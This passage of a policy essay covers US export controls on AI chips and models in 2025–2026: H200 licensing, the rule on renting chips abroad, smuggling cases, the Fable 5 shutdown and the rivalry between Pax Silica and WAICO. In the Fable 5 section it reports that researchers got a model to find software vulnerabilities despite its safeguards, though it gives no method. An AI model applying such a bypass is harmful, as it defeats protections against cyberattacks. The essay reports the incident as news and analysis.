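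Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had explained the July decision by saying that Chinese developers should "get addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had hidden tracking or shutdown functions. Nvidia denied that it did. Members of Congress had given some grounds for the suspicion by proposing that exported chips report their location. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October.

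### The H200 and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much better chip. It has the same TPP score as the H100, with more memory, while the H20 scores only 2,368:

15,832 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 6.7

The H200 was a generation behind the Blackwell chips that American companies were buying. The rule that followed in January, set out in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), covered the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Officials would consider each license application on its merits instead of presuming denial. To qualify, chips had to have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, which excluded Blackwell chips such as the B200.

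An exporter must show that its Chinese sales will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers and keep the chips away from military users. The application must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, according to the Federal Register. An independent American laboratory tests every shipment to confirm that the chips match their description.

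*BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the data-centre company Introl, also reports a 25% tariff and a cap that limits the volume of a chip sold to China to 50% of the volume sold in the United States. The testing condition makes the tariff possible because the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China. The government thus kept a share of the sales without formally taxing exports.

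The laboratory can confirm what a chip is, but it cannot check who uses it in Shanghai a year later. That check depends on the Chinese buyer's own screening and on BIS, which can probably verify little inside China.

### Dependence or help for a rival

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Chinese engineers who can get Nvidia chips keep writing software for Nvidia's CUDA system, and Huawei loses revenue and customers who would find faults in its products. Meanwhile, the United States keeps the newest chips for itself and its partners.

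The argument against selling H200 chips to China starts from the country's shortage of computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that the sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, which help it build better frontier models. Older chips are good enough for this if a laboratory can buy many of them. Fedasiuk's *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (2026) supports exporting American compute widely, "just not to China".

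Early events supported parts of both arguments. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, at least ten times Kessler's estimate of Huawei's total AI chip output in 2025. But in January 2026 Chinese customs officials began turning H200s away, and the government then approved only a first batch for a few large companies. Nvidia told investors in February that it had earned nothing yet from H200 sales in China.

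Chinese companies will become dependent on American chips only if their government lets them, and it has treated those chips as a temporary supplement to domestic ones. It could also approve H200s only for the laboratories that need them most and make everyone else buy from Huawei. The United States would then face stronger competition from China's best models, while Huawei kept most of its home market.

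### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese laboratory can use chips without bringing them into China by renting them in another country and sending its training program over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this the "path of least resistance" around the controls. BIS had held for nearly twenty years that providing computing power over a network does not count as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access*.

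On 31 May 2026 the bureau reminded exporters that a 2023 rule still required them to seek licences for chips meant for any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to another country (BIS, 2026). Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* notes that data centres that had already received chips without a valid licence could keep using them for the time being. The guidance was clearer about a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buying chips than about a Malaysian company buying them for itself and renting them to a Chinese customer.

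The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses that case. BIS published the rule but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

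The rule controls the chips, not the rental itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP:

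12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which score the same as the H100. The training used 2,788,000 chip-hours, which would take about five months on 758 of these chips. A Chinese laboratory can therefore still rent enough computing power to repeat the training run that alarmed investors in January 2025, but training a frontier model of late 2026 requires far more.

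### A data centre in Johor, before and after

Suppose a Beijing laboratory wants to rent 4,000 B200s in a Malaysian company's data centre in the state of Johor.

Before 19 November, the Malaysian company could order the chips without a licence for Malaysia, install them and rent them to the laboratory. Engineers in Beijing would then train their model over the internet. This may have carried some legal risk even then, because BIS asserted in the new rule that some earlier deployments for Chinese customers already needed a licence, a claim Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

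Since 19 November, the shipment to Malaysia has needed a licence whoever the final customer is. The rental creates a second licence requirement, because it is far over the threshold:

4,000 × 36,000 = 144 million TPP

The rule counts data centres together if they share work over a network, so the owner could not stay below the limit by splitting the work among 20 buildings with 200 chips each. The rule also covers changes of use, such as buying the chips for Malaysian banks and switching them to the Beijing laboratory a year later. It applies even if the person who then has the chips took no part in the original sale.

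If the chips were already serving the laboratory, the Malaysian company has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that needs new Nvidia chips every few years. An American company in Johor would avoid the licence requirement for Malaysia if the exporter reported the shipment, but it would still need a licence to serve the Beijing laboratory on this scale.

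The laboratory could rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. That would work for answering customers' questions, which a company can divide among many machines, but not well for training one large model. The laboratory could also try to buy H200s for use in China. The January rule makes this easier than buying them for its own subsidiary in Johor, because officials still presume that they will deny licences to Chinese-owned companies abroad. This is a strange result if the purpose is to limit Chinese training, since American officials can inspect a building in Johor much more easily than one in Shanghai.

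How much the rule slows Chinese laboratories depends on the share of their computing power they rent abroad, which outsiders can only estimate. Any slowdown would also make foreign users of free Chinese models such as Kimi wait longer for the next release.

By the end of November 2026, access to advanced American chips looked like this:

| Buyer | What it may have | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
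| UAE government and approved companies | AI chips without a licence | Investment in American data centres |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | Security and reporting |
| QAI, Qatar | Up to 100,000 chips through 2028 | Security and customer checks |
| US-run data centres in Qatar | Up to 200,000 chips through 2028 | Security and customer checks |
| Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Chips under licence | BIS approval |
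| Approved customers in China | H200 and similar chips under licence | Testing, screening and a volume cap |

### Smuggling

Lutnick judged that the five newly licensed countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, in the words of the rule quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Diversion usually means that a company in a third country orders chips legally and then sends them on to China. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

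Court cases give firmer evidence about smuggling methods. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro over about $2.5 billion in sales to a Southeast Asian company that allegedly passed many of the servers on to China. Johnson also mentions reported deals worth $12 billion between Nvidia and the data-centre company Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have gone to China.

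Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. Both criminal cases contradict that, although the accused were customers and middlemen, not Nvidia.

Enforcement has been uneven. In February 2026 BIS fined the American company Applied Materials $252 million, twice the value of the chipmaking equipment it had sent to China through South Korea. But *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the administration had published no additions to its main trade blacklist since October 2025. Officials had approved the listing of more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek and firms accused of illegally acquiring Nvidia chips, but had not yet added them. Kessler reportedly held the list back to avoid raising tensions with China. Smugglers who are not on the list can keep trading, so the delay probably makes the new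 licences less effective.

The remote-access rule could also increase smuggling, because a laboratory that can no longer rent chips in Johor has a stronger reason to buy them from smugglers. The licences for Southeast Asia are meant to prevent this, but BIS will have to review many more applications and check what happens to the chips afterwards.

### Bills in Congress

Members of both parties have tried to limit the president's discretion over chip sales. In 2025 the Senate backed a measure that would have made chip companies offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. Congress dropped it from the final defence bill that December, but the January rule on the H200 contains a weaker version of it. Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. This could expose smuggling, but it would also give Chinese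 officials a new argument for telling companies to avoid Nvidia.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would give BIS explicit power over foreigners' use of controlled technology through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. It still needed to pass the Senate, where two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored a version. The administration could issue its November rule without this power because the rule restricts shipments of chips. The rule therefore does little about chips that American companies already own and rent out from data centres in the United States, which the bill could cover.

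A law would be harder to reverse than the rules of 2025 and 2026, so even a strict one would help foreign buyers plan.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The administration also applied export controls to finished models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners.

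Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, and officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The European Union lost the access to Mythos that it had been offered days earlier after weeks of negotiation.

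The letter gave no details of the security concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, later said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a White House official who called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

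Anthropic answered that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other models could find them too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 among those models. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, and the government published no evidence against it. If Anthropic was right, an attacker abroad could have downloaded a model able to find the same vulnerabilities while paying customers waited for Fable 5 to return.

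The dispute may have had other causes. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman also mentions a claim that the company had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications firm without the White House's permission.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to roughly 100 American companies, federal agencies and laboratories. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government early access to future models, and staff and computing power for testing them. Lutnick reserved the right to revisit the decision.

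### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal grounds the letter cited. One was a regulation on military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. The other was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

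American law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Letting a foreign employee handle Fable's weights probably counts as such a release. An ordinary user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The government could reply that enough answers let a rival copy the model through distillation, but according to the essay, this possibility probably does not make every answer a release.

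Rozenshtein was a little more favourable to the government, arguing that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters did not work. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, sued on 23 June over its own access and that of its developers in Canada. The order ended a week later with the question unsettled.

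The Remote Access Security Act might confirm that the government has a general power to restrict remote use of controlled technology. Its supporters want to stop Chinese laboratories from renting chips, but the same power could also make it easier to cut off a Canadian hospital's access to a model it relies on.

### What foreign customers could conclude

Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that buyers abroad now had to choose between American models they could lose at any time and open models, largely Chinese, that were slightly less capable and carried their own risks. *The Once and Future Fable 4*, an essay written while the models were offline, complained that the order had called into question "the reliability of the entire ‘American AI stack’". Bracy noted in *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* that European policymakers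 also reacted within days.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that cutting off allied safety institutes and cyber defenders made a shared crisis harder to handle. The restrictions also extended beyond Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the administration. In late June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of American organisations at the White House's request.

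Helberg defended the order in July, telling Seth that it was meant to protect vital systems in the United States and allied countries from cyberattack, and that the administration had worked out a safe way to release the models. Protecting those systems is a reasonable ground for delaying a dangerous model. But it doesn't explain a ban by nationality, since an American criminal could misuse Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one. It also doesn't explain why American companies got Mythos back before the allies whose infrastructure Helberg wanted to protect.

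The practical damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and any who had could go back to an older Claude model. The critics offered no figures on customers who changed supplier. Their argument is about the risk that Washington might later withdraw a model that a foreign bank or ministry has used for a year.

Clearer procedures would reduce that risk. The Atlantic Council proposed public criteria for restricting a model, a written finding of serious harm, and a 30-day limit on emergency orders unless officials produced new evidence. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposed a new agency to review security claims and, eventually, mutual recognition with allies. Foreign customers would benefit most from a notice period, because moving a simple service to another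 model takes weeks and Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply.

Until such rules exist, a careful foreign customer can test a second model in advance and keep a copy on its own machines. This requires an open-weight model, and the best open-weight model in December 2026 was Chinese.

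## Rival coalitions: Pax Silica and China's AI organisation, December 2025 to December 2026

A government worried about losing access to foreign AI can also become an official partner of the country that supplies it. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on the supply chains behind AI. In July 2026 China and other countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. By August American officials had drafted a letter telling partner countries that they could not belong to both.

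### What Pax Silica's members have agreed to

Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the mineral used to make silicon. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the State Department had always presented the group as more about AI than semiconductors, though some Indian media saw it as a semiconductor club.

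In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, the signatories say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and act together against dumping and overcapacity. Washington and Brussels usually make these complaints about China, though the declaration does not name it. The signatories also mean to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. In return, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology.

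The declaration's word "endeavour" means only "try", so Washington can refuse a member's chip licence without breaking the declaration. Singapore, a founding member, signed another Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. The next day the Commerce Department announced that most buyers in Singapore would need a licence for advanced chips.

The declaration calls for partners "committed to fair market practices" but contains nothing about democracy or human rights, which Biden's officials had written into their conditions for data centres. These terms made it easier for Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to join.

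Nine signatories joined Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union. By August it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Several members control something the others need. The Netherlands has the lithography company ASML, Chile and Kazakhstan have minerals, and Panama has its canal.

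Taiwan, which makes most of the world's best AI chips, is not a signatory to the Pax Silica declaration, though it signed a joint statement with the United States about it in January 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Most members do not recognise Taiwan as a state, which probably explains the separate arrangement. The supply chain can work without Taiwan's signature, but a coalition preparing for supply disruptions has to account for Taiwan, where they would do the most damage.

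### From declarations to projects

In June, Helberg, who designed Pax Silica, called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). It had not yet achieved much by that standard in its first year.

In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. It hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to this. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) looked for the money in public records and could not establish how much Congress had provided or the department had spent. The sum is also small for the purpose. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026:

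$700 billion ÷ $250 million = 2,800

Public money can still help where companies hesitate to invest, such as in a mineral refinery that Chinese competitors could undercut, but it would pay for only a few such projects.

The most detailed project is Pax Pass, a system for speeding AI hardware through customs, starting in Panama. An exporter would attach a cryptographic record to a shipment so that officials could check that nobody had altered the details on the way. Software would compare the record with cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping data to estimate the risk. Shipments that qualified as trusted would get faster processing, and inspectors could concentrate on the others. Panamanian law would still govern the customs decision.

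On 12 August the State Department invited bids for a cargo system of this kind, called "Silicon Highway", and promised up to $50 million. Bidders had eight days to apply. Bureaucracy Times found no confirmed winner by mid-November, and the official listing still showed the programme's total funding as $0, though the reason could be clerical.

A working system could make smuggling harder, because a false label would no longer match the electronic record. Panama is an odd place to begin if that is the aim, since the known smuggling routes for AI chips run through Southeast Asia. The rules also matter to companies outside the coalition, because whoever decides which shippers count as trusted can give them an advantage over competitors. The State Department has not explained how a rejected company could appeal.

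Other parts of Pax Silica are at an early stage. Stanford University agreed to develop a manufacturing curriculum, called Foundry School, for institutions in member countries. Washington has also promoted an export "concierge", which would be useful if it helped foreign companies through the American licensing system. In the Philippines, a planned "economic security zone" for manufacturing and data centres would be about the size of 3,000 football fields. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in November that tens of thousands of Filipinos had protested against the plan. Helberg had presented the zone as the first of a network, so other governments will probably watch how Manila handles the opposition.

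The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November comes closest to an agreement on common action. Its ten signatories are the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed on a common way to identify which technologies and infrastructure to protect, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The technologies are those whose theft would give a hostile country a military, intelligence or economic advantage, and the infrastructure includes ports, power grids and communications networks. The signatories also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security.

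Export controls often fail because one country restricts a machine that its neighbour still sells. If the ten signatories agree on which technologies are sensitive, they can at least find such gaps. However, the Netherlands, Germany and the European Union did not sign, and the group will need Dutch cooperation if it wants to control chipmaking equipment.

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the new declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was politicising and blockading the supply chain. The declaration restricts no shipments, so "blockading" is too strong, but the signatories do want stricter enforcement of existing controls that restrict many.

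### What 35 governments signed in June

At the June summit, the State Department also presented the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, a separate text about AI policy. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 35 signatory countries and regions. Governments could sign the statement without joining Pax Silica, as Bahrain did, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

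The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation that lets companies test, deploy and expand AI systems. They plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips. They also want cross-border venture capital, more access to compute, and progress in "trusted AI models", both open and closed. Including open models helps countries that want to adapt a model to their own language. But the governments did not define "trusted", and Washington would probably not apply the word to Qwen or Kimi.

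They also agreed to explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. The idea is attractive to a middle-sized technology producer such as South Korea or Italy, because it would make the country a seller as well as a customer. But the rules of the American AI Exports Program allow less joint exporting than the phrase suggests, since they normally exclude a foreign developer's closed model from packages for any country except the developer's own.

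Regulation is an awkward subject for European signatories. Italy signed the statement, according to Decode39's *America's new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies*, but it is bound by the EU's AI law, which it cannot change alone. The Italian government can reconcile the statement with the law by arguing that European rules are already pro-innovation. American officials disagree, and the statement includes no way to settle the dispute.

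The signatories mentioned "fair competition" once, in the preamble, and attached no rule to it. A commitment that suppliers must price each layer separately, or let customers take their data elsewhere, might have been useful. The signatories did not mention competition authorities, privacy, free expression, government censorship or the safety of advanced models. They referred to "secure and trusted" systems but did not agree on how to test one.

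For a buyer, the most serious omission is a promise of continued supply. When the governments signed on 25 June, Washington's order against foreign use of two Anthropic models was still in force. The signatories could have asked for advance notice of such orders, or for equal treatment of allied users. Instead, they expressed a shared wish to "expand access to AI compute", which would not help a hospital that had just lost access to its model.

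The statement also contains no ban on working with China, and no mention of WAICO. This became important in August.

### The American argument about sovereignty

AI sovereignty is popular with governments that fear depending on the United States or China. American officials have tried to redefine what it requires.

In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He argued that no country could build the whole AI stack alone, and that any country that waited until it could would fall behind. He said countries should adopt the best available technology at once, while their own companies worked on theirs. His definition still included a good deal of national control, with sovereign infrastructure, data, models and policies "within your borders, under your control".

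Helberg's version of sovereignty in June required much less control. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he contrasted "digital sovereignty", the attempt to own every layer, with "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs". On this view, countries should specialise, trade with trusted partners and compete at the frontier.

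The economic part of this argument is good, but a country that contributes to research may still be unable to keep a service running. A Dutch engineer may help design the next lithography machine while a Dutch ministry depends on a foreign model that its supplier can withdraw. Helberg's definition also suits Japan better than Costa Rica, which signed the Pax Silica Declaration but has little prospect of competing at the frontier. In practice, a small country needs to know who can switch a system off and how soon a replacement would be ready.

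The European Union joined Pax Silica without accepting Helberg's view. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), published the day he spoke, says that international cooperation would contribute to the EU's own "tech sovereignty". The Commission had just adopted a package of measures for that purpose, including a second Chips Act. The declaration is loose enough that Brussels can treat it as help in becoming less dependent, even if Washington treats it as a substitute for that effort.

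### The rejection of global governance

The American case against global rules follows from the same preference for national decisions. Kratsios argued that AI governance must be local because it should serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people". He complained that the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and that emphasising speculative risks protected established companies and left out poorer countries. At the June summit Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, urged countries to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" in the United Nations and WAICO.

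Officials' second reason is that they distrust who writes the rules. The AI Action Plan said that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, as Nextgov noted. The concern is reasonable, but if American experts leave a standards committee, the Chinese companies will still be there, and countries that buy cameras may still follow the standards it adopts.

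Local governance would also mean accepting local decisions that Washington dislikes, including the European rules that Vance and Helberg criticised. The administration thus defends national choice more firmly against the United Nations than when a government chooses strict rules. Kratsios's argument would be more convincing if he had said what Washington would do when a partner's "sovereign policies" cost an American company money.

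### China's offer

China presents its offer as the more inclusive one. On 26 July 2025, three days after Trump published his AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The Chinese government released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. It called for shared infrastructure, open-source cooperation, training for poorer countries, common technical standards, and exchanges of information about risks, and it gave the United Nations a central role.

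Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported that Li also proposed WAICO at the conference. Chinese state media presented it as an answer to the Global South's call for help in closing the "digital and intelligent divide" (CGTN, 2026). Few American proposals are aimed so directly at countries without large AI companies. Pax Silica's declaration is mainly about countries that own part of the supply chain.

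Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, and to guide AI in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction". China therefore also claims to be fair, and its ministry defines the word no better than the Pax Silica governments do. The ministry's summary does not state a budget, voting rules or how much compute members can expect.

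The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, along with ten African countries. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Their signatures brought the total to at least 34.

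Brazil and Indonesia, both large democracies, matter most in the contest for customers. Washington imposed a chip licence requirement on them in November 2026, but it also covered Singapore, so membership of WAICO is unlikely to have been the reason.

| Agreement | Date | Signatories | What they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7, then 25 by August 2026 | Non-binding aims on supply chains |
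| AI Opportunity statement | June 2026 | 35 | Non-binding aims on regulation, investment and joint exports |
| WAICO agreement | July 2026 | 29, then at least 34 | Founding an international organisation |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | A common way to identify sensitive assets, and five proposed working groups |

WAICO is formally open to all sovereign states, as *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) notes, so China can claim that countries can join without giving up American technology. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which lent the organisation some legitimacy. The conference that followed drew representatives of 102 countries and international organisations and produced 20.36 billion yuan ($3 billion) in intended purchases, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note*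 (2026). Intended purchases are not contracts, but the figure suggests that China combines diplomacy with sales as much as the United States does.

Beijing's idea of sovereignty emphasises the authority of governments. In a 2023 initiative on AI governance, China asked suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, and opposed exclusive groups that keep others from developing AI. Sovereignty of this kind protects a poor country against pressure from a foreign supplier. It also protects a government that wants its chatbots to avoid the subject of corruption, in which case citizens may gain less freedom than their government does.

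China also uses its control over supplies. During the tariff war it restricted exports of minerals that other countries could hardly buy elsewhere, and in mid-2026 its officials discussed limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. Under the terms China has published, WAICO's open membership doesn't protect members from either measure, so they would be in much the same position as Singapore in Pax Silica.

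### The August letter

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, at the summit where Landau attacked WAICO by name. Three weeks later, its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both, and officials in Washington were alarmed, according to a Reuters report summarised in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

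The State Department drafted a letter to the 35 governments that had signed the AI Opportunity statement. In it, officials urged countries to choose deliberately, writing that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They described the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and did not name China. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether the wording would change first. The department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

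The draft claims more than the governments had accepted. The State Department itself had described the AI Opportunity statement as an agreement on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision", and some of the 35, such as Bahrain, had not signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Neither text forbids membership of another organisation. The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies* reported that, at the launch in December 2025, the department called Pax Silica "a positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others".

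Kazakhstan has reasons to refuse to choose between the two coalitions. It borders both China and Russia, trades heavily with them, and exports much of its oil through Russia. It also has minerals that chipmakers want, which gives it some bargaining power with Washington. If American officials forced it to choose, they might lose a supplier that Pax Silica was meant to attract.

Washington also has little to withhold through Pax Silica itself. The fund had no confirmed spending, and Pax Pass had no confirmed contractor. American chips are a much stronger inducement, but the Commerce Department handles them separately and has not treated all members well. Neither the declaration nor the reported parts of the letter specifies what a country would gain by giving up WAICO for Pax Silica.

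Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but this is weak evidence of a punishment, since more than half of Pax Silica's members did not sign it either. A small inner group does give Washington a way to deal with the problem raised in the letter, because it can share sensitive plans with ten governments and leave the wider membership open.

### Can an exclusive coalition be free?

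Any group can set conditions for its members, and a government that accepts them voluntarily is still free. The letter also concerns diplomatic membership, not purchases, so a country could still download Kimi after leaving WAICO or rent servers from Amazon after joining it. If the rule applied only to membership, the direct harm to a hospital or a software company would be small.

The best argument for exclusion is secrecy. If members of Pax Silica exchange lists of weak points in their ports or plan export controls together, they need to know that no participant will pass the information to Beijing. This justifies strict conditions for the working groups proposed in San Francisco, but not for the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement, who share little more than an attitude to regulation.

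The draft letter therefore fits badly with an offer that Washington calls free. Kratsios told governments in New Delhi that American companies would win "on the merits" in open competition, and a supplier confident of that has less need to make customers choose sides first. The letter also supports China's complaint about small circles. A ministry is likely to get better terms if both powers think they could lose its business.

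IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) warned that the rivalry could produce parallel digital worlds, one centred on Washington and the other on Beijing. So far, some members of each coalition still use the other side's technology. Singapore helped to found Pax Silica while its national AI programme built a language model on Alibaba's Qwen. Indonesia helped to found WAICO and hosts Amazon and Microsoft data centres. A real division would require rules on what members may buy, such as a ban on Chinese models in government offices. Neither coalition's published commitments include a general rule of that kind.

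### Countries that want a global body

In September 2026 twenty countries called for a global body to oversee AI, which neither coalition offers. Pax Silica deals with supply and investment, and WAICO's published aims do not include a power to inspect laboratories.

In August 2025, the United Nations created a panel of 40 scientific experts on AI and the yearly dialogue that Kratsios criticised. They can inform governments and bring them together, but they cannot order a company to test a model or delay its release. An oversight body with those powers would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites in countries that have agreed to let them in.

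That model depends on cooperation from the countries that host the sites. Nearly all the laboratories that build frontier models are in the United States and China, so an organisation created by twenty other governments could not inspect them without those two countries' consent. The Trump administration has rejected the idea outright. China favours global governance in principle, but it has not offered to open DeepSeek or Alibaba to foreign inspectors.

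The twenty would still have some influence as customers, since the leading American AI platforms have most of their users abroad. A large enough group of countries could require an independent safety test before a model goes on sale, as they do for medicines and aircraft. Suppliers might comply to keep the market, but they might also delay their best models there, and Washington might treat the requirement as an attack on its companies. A small or poor country would therefore take a considerable risk by acting alone.

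### Washington and Beijing talk to each other

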